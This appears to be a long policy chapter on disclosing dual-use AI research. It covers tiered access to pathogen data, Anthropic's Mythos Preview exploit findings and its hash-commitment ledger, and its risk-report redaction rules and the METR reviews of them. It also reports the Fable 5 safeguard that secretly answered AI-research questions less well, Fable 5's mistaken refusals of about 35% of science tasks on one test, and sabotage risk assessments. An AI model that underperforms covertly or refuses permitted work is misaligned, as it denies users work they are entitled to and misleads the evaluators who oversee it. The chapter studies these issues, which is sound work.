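### Grading pathogen data by risk

The Paraphrase team restricted the results of a study. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose restricting some of the data that people use to train biological AI models. They argue that computing power and programming skill are now widely available, whereas new data about pathogens still take money and expertise to produce. They would sort such data into five Biosecurity Data Levels:

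| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Who could use the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All other biological subjects, which account for the vast majority of data | Anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Users with managed access, whose activity the provider logs |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Users with an accredited identity |
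| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread | Users with approval for a specific purpose |
| 4 | Changes that make possible pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms | Users who have passed screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would work in a "trusted research environment", a secure computer system that holds the data. They would send their code to the system, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way through OpenSAFELY. A model trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay in the system, since its weights might contain the dangerous knowledge.

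The plan covers only newly created data, because governments can't recall what is already public. It also lifts the restrictions for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when sharing data quickly saves lives.

There is some evidence that leaving data out of training limits what a model can do. The developers of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, left out viral proteins, and it did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. Evo 2 did poorly on similar tests after its developers excluded some viral genomes. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between their data levels rest on an untested assumption that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous as training data than its genetic sequence alone. Some models already use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will thrive. If larger models can do this reliably, data at the lower levels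 could provide much of what the higher levels are meant to protect.

If the restrictions did work, they might make other kinds of openness safer. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that developers would have less reason to withhold open-weight models if the data for retraining them to do harm were hard to get.

Other proposals restrict the finished design programs. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) recommends tiered access, partly because a provider that controls access can also oversee how people use the programs. It was written for NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. NTI's Jaime Yassif agrees that access to data should depend on risk, but considers it an open question how much data such a system must cover. Restricting only data about human pathogens might not stop someone determined to cause harm, and a wider system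 would burden many more scientists.

### Objections to tiers

A committee that controls access to research can be slow or unfair. Bloomfield and colleagues point to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which uses committees to screen requests for human genetic data. Some requests take months, and scientists have complained that decisions seem arbitrary or aimed at research the committees dislike. Appeals are difficult or impossible. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board with clear technical rules, guaranteed deadlines and appeals to a separate body. They would apply the same rules to private companies and government-funded scientists.

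IBBIS meets part of this standard by explaining its refusals, but the applicant's reply goes back to IBBIS. Its technical lead is also an author of the Paraphrase study, and Microsoft, which led the study, paid for the endowment. A critic who suspects a mistake in the paper must therefore ask an organisation connected with its authors for the evidence. There is no sign that this has influenced a decision, but IBBIS could answer the concern by publishing how many requests it receives and refuses, and by letting applicants appeal to an outside body.

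Even a fair committee may favor some applicants over others. A professor at a famous university can prove a legitimate interest more easily than an independent researcher or a scientist at an institution the committee has never heard of. IBBIS helps by being willing to accept an explanation in place of an affiliation, but applicants who rely on one still have to do more work. Small laboratories may also be unable to afford the secure computers that the top data levels require. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared system for these laboratories, with users' fees helping to cover its running costs.

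Tiered data can also leak. Once IBBIS has sent someone a file, it depends on that person to keep it secure and honour the agreement. A non-disclosure promise will discourage a scientist with a career to lose, but it doesn't help once a copy has been stolen. Trusted research environments offer better protection because the data never leaves them. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest hidden marks that would identify the source of a leaked file, and decoy records that raise an alarm when someone opens them. They admit that such marks are hard to preserve when someone edits the data, and that hiding sensitive data from the people working on it may be impossible.

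A leak does less damage if the material is only moderately dangerous. Alexanian claimed that releasing the Paraphrase sequences might make an attacker's work somewhat easier, not that it would "open the floodgates". A tier that delays or deters some attackers could be worthwhile for such material, but it would be a poor safeguard for information that could cause a catastrophe if a single copy leaked.

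All this costs money for as long as the material remains sensitive. Microsoft could afford an endowment, but a university laboratory that finds the next flaw probably could not. Using an existing system would be cheaper. Alexanian said in October 2025 that IBBIS was discussing similar arrangements with other groups that held hazardous data.

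## Claude Mythos Preview: a system card without general release of the model

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that had found thousands of weaknesses in software that runs much of the internet. Anthropic had to decide how to describe both the weaknesses and the model, a larger problem than the Paraphrase team faced with one weakness in a handful of screening programs. It published a 244-page system card and a long technical post, but gave only selected organisations access to the model.

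Anthropic noted that this was its first system card for a model it was not offering for general commercial use. In tests, Mythos Preview had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. People can use that skill to repair software or to attack it, and Anthropic held back general release so that repairs could come first. Its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model, and Anthropic judged in the card that the risk of catastrophe from the model was low. Readers had to take some of the card's conclusions on trust, including that the model's gains had not come from AI speeding up Anthropic's research.

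Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long. Like OpenAI with GPT-2, it limited access to gain time, but it chose the first users for their ability to fix software.

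### What the technical post disclosed

The post *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. It contains three kinds of material, which outsiders could check to very different degrees.

| Material | What Anthropic published | What an outsider could check in April |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate results | Counts of successes, with comparisons to earlier models | Whether the test was a fair one, but not the counts |
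| Patched flaws | Full technical explanations | The flaw, the repair and the reasoning |
| Unpatched flaws, over 99% of the total | General descriptions, some with a hash | Almost nothing until Anthropic published the details |

The most quoted aggregate result compares how often two models turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits. Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found the flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, and Mozilla had fixed them all in the next version. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. *How scary is Claude Mythos* gives the success rates as 1% and 72%.

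According to a footnote to the post, the test program imitated one part of Firefox without the browser's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer, or its other defences. The 181 exploits would therefore not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's machine. The gap between the two models is still striking, since both were tested on the same weakened target.

The post also compares the model's severity ratings with those of security contractors hired by Anthropic, who reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly the same rating in 89% of cases. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if this held for the rest, they would have over a thousand more critical flaws. But the 198 reports were not a random sample, because Anthropic sent the contractors the most severe findings first.

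Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard now covers a much larger sample. On 2 November, it showed that Claude models and outside firms gave exactly the same severity rating to 88.0% of 1,868 findings. Claude models rated 302 of those findings critical, but the firms agreed on only 170 of them (56%). Including the few findings they upgraded to critical, the firms counted 189 critical flaws. The high overall agreement comes mostly from flaws rated one level below critical, so it is poor support for an estimate of the number of critical flaws.

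Carlini and colleagues explained several patched flaws line by line, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. They reported that a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. The run that found the main flaw cost less than $50, but they noted that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. To show what the model could do with harder problems, they gave it a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. The post describes two of these exploits, chosen as the best demonstrations, both for flaws that Linux developers had fixed more than a year earlier.

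### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Anthropic could not describe the remaining 99% without giving attackers a list of targets. It followed coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw first warns the program's maintainers and gives them a fixed period to repair it. The finder then publishes the details, whether or not the repair is ready. Without a deadline, maintainers could leave the flaw alone indefinitely while users assumed the program was safe.

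Anthropic promised to publish the details behind the post's sealed documents within 90 plus 45 days of reporting each flaw. Its policy generally allows 45 days between a fix and full publication because many users are slow to install updates.

The volume of findings has strained this system. By 2 November, Claude models had found 37,966 candidate flaws. Six outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects, 3,225 of them without outside review. The maintainers had repaired 629, about 12% of those reported. Volunteers maintain many such projects, and a model can find flaws much faster than they can repair them.

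Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of the November totals, including the number of flaws reported, were lower than October's because Anthropic had discovered that many of its findings were duplicates.

### How a hash commitment works

Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that their vague descriptions made some claims hard to verify. They therefore published hash commitments to 15 documents, each a report of a flaw or a working exploit.

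A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document using a public rule. The same document always produces the same hash, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one. With a good rule, nobody can work backwards from the hash to the document. The author publishes the hash now and the document later, and anyone can then recalculate the hash to check that the document matches the one published earlier.

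Suppose that Tern, the invented model from earlier, finds a serious flaw in line 4,817 of Larkspur, which has 9,000 lines of code. Its developer wants to prove that it knows the line without naming it. As a toy rule, it squares the number, divides by 9,973 and keeps the remainder:

4,817² = 23,203,489 = 2,326 × 9,973 + 6,291

The developer publishes 6,291. After Larkspur's makers fix the flaw, the developer reveals the number 4,817, and anyone can repeat the calculation. If the developer falsely claimed line 4,818 instead, the remainder would be 5,953, which doesn't match the published 6,291.

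The toy rule has a serious weakness, since 5,156 also leaves a remainder of 6,291. A dishonest developer could commit to 6,291 and choose later which of the two lines to reveal. Anthropic used a standard rule called SHA-3, in a version with 2²²⁴ possible results, or about 2.7 × 10⁶⁷. Two documents with the same hash must exist, because there are more possible documents than hashes. But to swap one document for another later, an author would have to find such a pair in advance, which would take about 2¹¹² attempts, or roughly 5 × 10³³, far more than any computer could make.

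Even SHA-3 would not protect a secret as short as a line number, because an outsider can hash every number from 1 to 9,000 in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding random text to the secret before hashing it. If the developer puts a random 39-digit number after "4817", an outsider has to try up to 9,000 × 10³⁹ combinations. The developer reveals the random number together with the line.

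The documents that Anthropic now commits to on its dashboard contain a description, technical details, steps to reproduce the flaw and a separate hash of any test file. None of the listed fields is random text, but this probably matters little because someone guessing a document's contents would have to reproduce a long technical report word for word.

A commitment proves that the author had a particular document by the time other people saw the hash, but not that the document is true or the flaw severe. Carlini and colleagues noted that the files could even be empty. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-M8R2AWBV · torvalds/linux* (2026), a published finding in the Linux kernel, states that the model found the flaw by reading the code and that nobody has yet reproduced it by running the program. A reader could confirm that such a report matched its hash and still be unsure how serious the flaw was.

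An author could also abuse commitments by making many guesses and revealing only those that turned out right. Anthropic's dashboard guards against this because the hash of a withdrawn finding stays in the public list, marked as withdrawn, so readers can count the failures.

### Which commitments Anthropic has opened

As of 17 July, Anthropic had not published the documents behind the 15 hashes in its April post. This did not necessarily break its promise, because the document for a flaw reported on the day of the post would not have been due until 20 August. Readers can't calculate the deadline for a particular document because the date of the private report is also secret. But one of the sealed reports concerned a cryptography library flaw that became public on the morning of the post, so by July there was less reason to keep that report sealed.

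Some of the sealed flaws may have become public by other routes. AWS (2026) thanked Anthropic in an advisory about a flaw in Firecracker, its program for running virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical machine). Anthropic had sealed a document about a flaw in an unnamed program of that kind. The two flaws may well be the same, but only the sealed document could settle this, because AWS's advisory would not produce the same hash.

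In May Anthropic launched the dashboard with a separate list of commitments, called the ledger, which had 7,349 entries by November. The ledger uses a different version of SHA-3 from the April post, so readers can't look up the post's 15 hashes in it.

Many ledger entries have been opened since. One of them, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-QRHVDRQ1 · unicorn* (2026), shows how the process should work. Anthropic reported the flaw to the maintainer on 9 April, a fix came out on 4 August, and Anthropic published the details on 17 August, 130 days after the report. Anyone can download the document and check its hash. Trail of Bits, an outside firm, had confirmed the flaw and rated it medium severity.

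The hashes in the April post are better evidence of timing than the ledger's date of 9 April, because readers could see and copy them the day the post appeared. Anthropic takes the ledger's commitment dates from its own records and warns that they can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash. The ledger was not public until May.

About three weeks after the launch, Garrity thought the ledger's progress was poor, as he wrote in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* for the security company VulnCheck. He counted only 27 opened findings, with none added since the launch, and another ten that were still unopened past the 90-day mark. He also found the policy contradictory. In one place Anthropic said it aimed to share details after 90 days or when a patch came out, whichever was sooner, and in another it said it would generally wait 45 days after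 the patch. The best-known flaw from the April post, in the operating system FreeBSD, was missing from the ledger.

Anthropic has since added the FreeBSD flaw. By November, the program had produced 230 entries for the CVE catalogue, the standard register of software flaws, and the dashboard listed the 95 that were public. The rest were awaiting the end of their disclosure period or publication by the authority that issues the entry. Garrity had called the ledger a meaningful first step that would matter only if Anthropic followed through, which it has done to a considerable extent.

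### Testing a model that few people could use

Readers without access to the model could study the patched flaws to test the April claims, but could not run the model themselves. Several groups with access ran the model, and their results broadly support Anthropic's central claim about its ability to write exploits.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested Mythos Preview on simulated cyberattacks. According to *How scary is Claude Mythos*, it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company's whole network, which would take a human expert days. Simulated networks may not have security staff watching for intruders, so this result doesn't show that the model could successfully attack a well-defended company.

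Academic researchers produced two harder tests within weeks of the announcement. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report the results:

- **ExploitBench**, built by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview gained full control of V8 with 21 of them. No other model managed any under the same conditions, though one managed two with its developer's own software around it.
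- **ExploitGym**, built mainly by university researchers, uses 898 patched flaws in a wider range of software. With a two-hour limit and some security defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

Anthropic ran the Claude models on both tests. For ExploitBench, it sent Lee and Brumley the full transcripts, and they verified the results. Lee was particularly impressed by one exploit because he had once discussed the same approach with another expert and they had dismissed it as too complex. That makes it less likely that the model copied the approach from its training data. But both tests specify which flaw to attack, so they measure skill at exploiting flaws, not finding them.

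The sceptics had a better case on finding flaws. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, an article on a security blog, points out that eight open-weight models tested by the company AISLE all detected the FreeBSD flaw, one of them at eleven cents per million tokens. Another company had used Opus 4.6 to exploit the flaw three days after the patch. Carlini and colleagues had already addressed the point about Opus 4.6, noting that it had needed human guidance and Mythos Preview had not. The strength of AISLE's result depends on how much code its models had to search, since recognising a flaw in a short passage is far easier than finding it among hundreds of files. But the result weakens the FreeBSD flaw as evidence that only Mythos Preview could have found such flaws.

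flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complained that only seven of the system card's 244 pages dealt with the danger that had kept the model off the market, and that those pages did not identify a single flaw by its CVE number. The technical post, published the same day, did identify some, but very few. In an April blog post, which the security magazine CSO reported on, Garrity could attribute only one CVE entry to Project Glasswing, although he thought the work looked promising.

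These complaints reflect much the same suspicion that OpenAI faced over GPT-2. A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising it, and the people best placed to contradict Anthropic were partners who had access to the model on Anthropic's terms. In May, according to Gizmodo, Anthropic changed its agreements so that partners could share important findings more widely, and Cloudflare's chief security officer soon described his company's experience in public. The ledger is a better answer to the charge of exaggeration, because it includes findings that Anthropic later had to withdraw and outsiders can check it without Anthropic's permission.

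### Whether the publications helped attackers

The post gave attackers some new information. In March, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In April, the post showed that a model could find and exploit flaws overnight for engineers with no security training. In Bostrom's terms this was an idea hazard, and the groups most able to act on it were other AI developers and governments. Cheng and colleagues expected such models to be widely available within 6 to 12 months anyway, so the post gave these groups only a limited head start.

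Carlini and colleagues also described the setup they used to run the model, and it was quite simple. This is elicitation, and someone could use a similar setup with an ordinary public model, as the post recommends that defenders do. As with Tern's prompts and tools, no patch will make the method obsolete.

Publishing full explanations of patched flaws probably added little risk. FreeBSD's maintainers released their patch on 26 March, and a working exploit was public by 29 March, nine days before Anthropic's post. Attackers can also locate a flaw by studying its patch. Still, Carlini and colleagues stressed that attackers do much of their damage through known flaws on machines whose owners haven't installed the update, and those owners gained nothing from a detailed account of the exploit.

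Describing the unpatched flaws is riskier. Attackers could learn nothing from the hashes, but they might learn something from the descriptions next to them. Mentioning a flaw in "every major web browser" gives them little help, because they already search browsers constantly. But one description refers to a virtual-machine program written in a memory-safe language, which is designed to prevent this kind of error, and that points to a much smaller group of programs. This description is a mild attention hazard, which Anthropic could have avoided by publishing the hash alone.

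The limits on access to the model also failed more directly, for reasons unrelated to the documents' contents. Tymoteusz, writing on the forum LessWrong, quotes a Bloomberg report that a small group gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. One member worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. The group guessed the model's online location from the pattern Anthropic had used for other models, which they had learned from a data breach at another company.

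### Fable 5 and the hidden safeguard

Access remained restricted for only nine weeks after the announcement. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a public version with additional safeguards. By late May, open-source maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The head start was therefore useful but far from sufficient, although these figures exclude any flaws the partners fixed in their own products.

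When a user sent Fable 5 a risky request about biology or cybersecurity, it passed the request to a less capable model and displayed a notice. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 answered requests about building advanced AI systems itself, but deliberately less well, and that the system card described this safeguard as "not visible to the user". According to WhyOps, Anthropic said the safeguard affected about 0.03% of traffic.

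Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard in a 319-page system card, but even a user who had read all of it would not have known whether a particular bad answer was the model's best attempt. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in *Behold Mythos!*, called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade performance on AI research without telling the user. The critic mkotlikov, in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, suspected a commercial motive, since the people most likely to trigger the safeguard were building models that might compete with Anthropic's.

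Concealment may improve security, because a user who sees a refusal knows to rephrase the request but may give up after a mediocre answer. But it also makes outside testing unreliable. An evaluator who measured Fable 5's skill at AI research, one of the abilities that safety evaluators most want to measure, would have recorded too low a score without any sign that something was wrong.

On 11 June Anthropic abandoned the hidden version. Noqta (2026) reports that flagged requests would now switch visibly to Opus 4.8, that software developers would receive an explanation for each refusal, and that Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

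Visible safeguards can obstruct testing as well. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long pieces of work, after misclassifying science questions as dangerous. Opus 4.8 finished those tasks, and only a separate log recorded the switch, so the evaluators had to score the tasks Fable 5 did alone separately. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic's data retention rules would have exposed its private questions. General release lets many more people examine a model, but they examine it together with its safeguards and terms of service.

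In October Anthropic replaced the division between partners and the public with three tiers of access for security professionals, who apply for the level that suits their work. The tiers resemble those IBBIS set up for the Paraphrase data, except that Anthropic can withdraw access.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI also published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, along with the paper *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many of the manuscripts had proofs written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics with software that checks every step of a proof.

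Anyone can run the checker on their own computer to establish that a Lean proof is valid, without access to the model or trust in OpenAI. A mathematician still needs to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the claim in the manuscript, because a valid proof of a different statement would not establish that claim. The manuscripts without Lean proofs need ordinary expert review, and OpenAI warned that they could contain errors. The Next Web reported that one of the most ambitious results, on a case of the Hodge conjecture, had not followed OpenAI's standard procedure.

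A Lean proof shows that a result is true, but not who found it, when, or with how much human help. A hash commitment shows only that someone had a document by a certain date, so the document's contents could still be false. Neither gives the model's failure rate. Readers can't tell from 722 manuscripts how many problems the model failed to solve, and a count of 181 exploits is likewise hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

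Anthropic could have offered equally strong proof in April by publishing a working exploit, which anyone could test, but an exploit for an unpatched program would have helped attackers. Most theorems don't carry that risk, and Anthropic's own mathematical results from Mythos Preview were easier to share. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could explain both while cryptographers still had time to change the designs.

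## Anthropic's Risk Reports: redaction rules and outside readers

Unlike a Lean proof or a patched software flaw, the claim that a company's models together pose little risk cannot be checked without trusting the company. Only the company holds the evidence, which includes tests of unreleased models, training records and interviews with staff. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore sets rules on what the company may remove from its risk reports and who reads the full versions (version 3.4, effective 8 July, sections 3.5 and 3.6). Anthropic adopted the policy voluntarily, while California and the European Union have separate legal rules on what a developer may withhold.

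### What Anthropic may remove

Anthropic aims to redact as little as possible and names four grounds for doing so:

- legal obligations, such as export controls, national security restrictions and contracts
- intellectual property, including technical details of models and training methods
- public safety, where someone could exploit the information to cause harm
- the privacy of individuals

The list is not exhaustive. Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of each redaction in the public version, but only aims to give a brief justification, which it warns will often be very general.

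Intellectual property is the broadest ground for redaction, and it used to be narrower. In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot risk report on sabotage, the danger that a model secretly undermines the work people give it. Anthropic redacted text from the pilot if it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or if it would expose commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify doing so (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic therefore had to weigh the public interest before removing a trade secret. It has since dropped that condition from the ground, and instead asks outside reviewers, when there are any, to weigh the public interest.

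Anthropic's promise to disclose redactions covers only text it removes from a longer document. Readers would not be alerted to evidence that was never in the internal report, so a report without redactions can still omit evidence that a reviewer finds useful. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers part of Anthropic's February report, which contained no specific redactions for METR to assess. METR still drew on unpublished material from an earlier review, including Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, and tried to mark where this evidence informed its conclusions.

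### When outside review is compulsory

Anthropic describes regular outside review as an experiment and a practice it is working towards. It commits to a full review only when a report meets two conditions.

The report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if there is "dramatic acceleration", which requires AI progress to reach both twice the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, in a way that makes further acceleration likely.

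In Anthropic's example of the doubling, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years of progress in one year would then be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

The report must also be "significantly redacted", meaning that the redactions remove information a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important. A reader of only the public version could therefore not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the conclusions.

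Suppose the developer of Tern, the invented bug-finding model, reports that Tern poses little risk because it failed in 48 of 50 attempts to attack a second program. If the developer redacts the program's name, readers can still follow the argument, though they may wonder how hard the program was to attack. If the developer redacts "48 of 50", readers have only the developer's word that the risk is low. Redacting that one figure makes the whole report significantly redacted.

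The public cannot apply this test, because it requires knowing what is missing. Anthropic's chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors, can each decide that a report meets it. The two conditions combine as follows:

| | Public version is enough to assess the conclusions | Report is significantly redacted |
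|---|---|---|
| **No model has crossed the research threshold** | Review optional | Review optional |
| **At least one model has crossed it** | Not covered by the minimum rule, though Anthropic's plans for such models include outside review | Full review compulsory |

The top right-hand cell shows the largest gap. Anthropic could redact nearly all its evidence on biological weapons, and no outsider would have to see it as long as the models had not crossed the threshold for automating research. The same is true of evidence that a model might deceive its operators. The Trust can close this gap in a particular case. Version 3.2 of the policy, released in April, gave it the power to request a review and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026), but that review may be private.

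The first condition also depends on Anthropic's own conclusion about its models. If the company wrongly decides that no model has crossed the threshold, the rule that would bring in someone to correct the mistake doesn't apply.

### What reviewers see and what they may publish

In a full review, Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It may hold back only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights, so being sensitive or likely to leak is not reason enough. It can divide the sections among several reviewers, so no single outsider necessarily reads the whole report.

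This creates several tiers of reader:

| Reader | What the reader receives |
|---|---|
| The public | A redacted version that discloses each redaction |
| Staff with regular clearance | A version with minimal redactions |
| At least 200 employees | The complete report |
| The board and the Trust | The report, with comments from inside the company |
| Outside reviewers in a full review | Their sections, redacted only for legal reasons, and probably answers to further questions |

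Reviewers assess the evidence and reasoning, say where they disagree, and recommend ways to reduce the risks. They also answer four questions about the redactions:

1. What is their general nature and scope?
2. Does the reviewer agree with the reasons Anthropic has given publicly?
3. Do they strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
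4. Do any of them matter to the reviewer's disagreements with the report?

The last question lets a reviewer warn the public that hidden text undermines a published claim, without revealing the text. But it covers only disagreements, so it doesn't require a reviewer to say when they accept a conclusion solely because of hidden evidence, which readers would also need to know.

Reviewers must keep confidential information to themselves, including a model's architecture, cost and size. Otherwise they may publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them during the review.

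The 200 employees are a separate check. Anthropic expects them to object if they think the public version leaves out too much, and they can report a breach of the policy anonymously. A company would find it hard to publish a misleading summary when 200 of its employees have read the full report. But they work for the company whose claims they are checking, and sharing the full report so widely increases the chance of a leak.

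### The first reviews

The redactions in Anthropic's early reports were fairly small. For the 2025 pilot, METR and Anthropic's internal Stress-Testing Team saw all the redacted text, and Anthropic asked both to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. METR (2025) compared the redacted and unredacted drafts and gathered further evidence in writing and in conversation. The report and the review both went through several revisions as a result.

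In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, from which Anthropic had redacted five passages. METR had access to the full text, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved some parts.

For Anthropic's February report, METR published both its original review of the section on automated research and an updated one that anticipated changes Anthropic was going to make to the public report. METR included an appendix on the differences between the two reviews and promised a third if the revised report departed from its expectations in any way that affected its opinion (METR, 2026). Readers can therefore see how METR's assessment changed, which they couldn't do if a developer settled everything with its reviewer before publication.

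### The August report and the factor of two

The August 2026 report was a harder test of the redaction rules, because one of its conclusions depended on how much of Anthropic's progress came from AI. In April, Anthropic had acknowledged in the Mythos Preview system card that it could not publicly substantiate its most direct evidence on this question. The rules did not cover that card because they apply to risk reports.

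In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be below that estimate than above it, but that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from one of the private report's leading indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

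The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial. In Anthropic's example of ninefold annual progress, it would separate a gain of about 76-fold from one of 81-fold, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. But a doubling is part of the test for dramatic acceleration, and readers of the public version could not tell how close to a doubling the company thought it was.

None of the four grounds seems to justify leaving this out. A competitor can't build anything from knowing that an estimate is 1.97, and Anthropic had already disclosed that AI was speeding up its research significantly. Anthropic also had the right to redact METR's review, yet the calculation became public in November.

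METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's early warning threshold. The weakness in the rule on compulsory review is that it depends on the judgment METR and Anthropic disagreed about, and METR could form its view only because Anthropic had invited it to see private evidence.

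METR published this review on 5 November, almost four months after the date it assessed. A review published within the policy's 30-day comment period would have been much more useful to anyone making decisions about those models.

A separate METR review covered the August report's section on misalignment. Anthropic could veto the review's publication or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues stated that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they made minor changes in response to its comments, but that their conclusions did not change while Anthropic checked the text. They had agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced a new approach to independent evaluators, and METR expected different terms in future. A veto is much more restrictive than the terms in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which only require a reviewer to protect confidential information. Even an unused veto may influence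 what a reviewer writes, and if Anthropic had used it, the public might never have learned of the review.

### The October assessment

METR published a much larger study on the same day as its review of the August report's research section. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) asked how far AI was speeding up the company's research. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's account of what it could see. The material included:

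- test scores for unreleased models
- records of training compute and the efficiency of algorithms
- staff surveys and about 15 interviews
- internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously

Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive. METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

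METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on them. This right covers evidence behind agreement as well as disagreement, so it fills the gap in Anthropic's fourth question. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

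METR's main conclusion was not redacted. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with significant uncertainty.

Some of the supporting evidence is also public. METR measured progress on Anthropic's version of a scale that combines many benchmarks, and found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval includes values well below and well above two, so the result doesn't establish whether the rate of progress had doubled. METR also reported that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it had seen no significant bottleneck likely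 to stop progress in the next 12 months. Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks. METR's view of them had changed several times as it received more detail, so the missing analysis would especially help readers judge how much confidence to have in the conclusion.

Under Anthropic's own policy, a risk report with this much missing would probably count as significantly redacted. Readers can see METR's conclusions and some of the measurements behind them, but most of the evidence that persuaded METR is hidden. METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and so another group with the same access might have reached a different estimate.

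Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that describing exactly what was driving the acceleration would disclose commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He said Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including how it stood against the thresholds in its policy.

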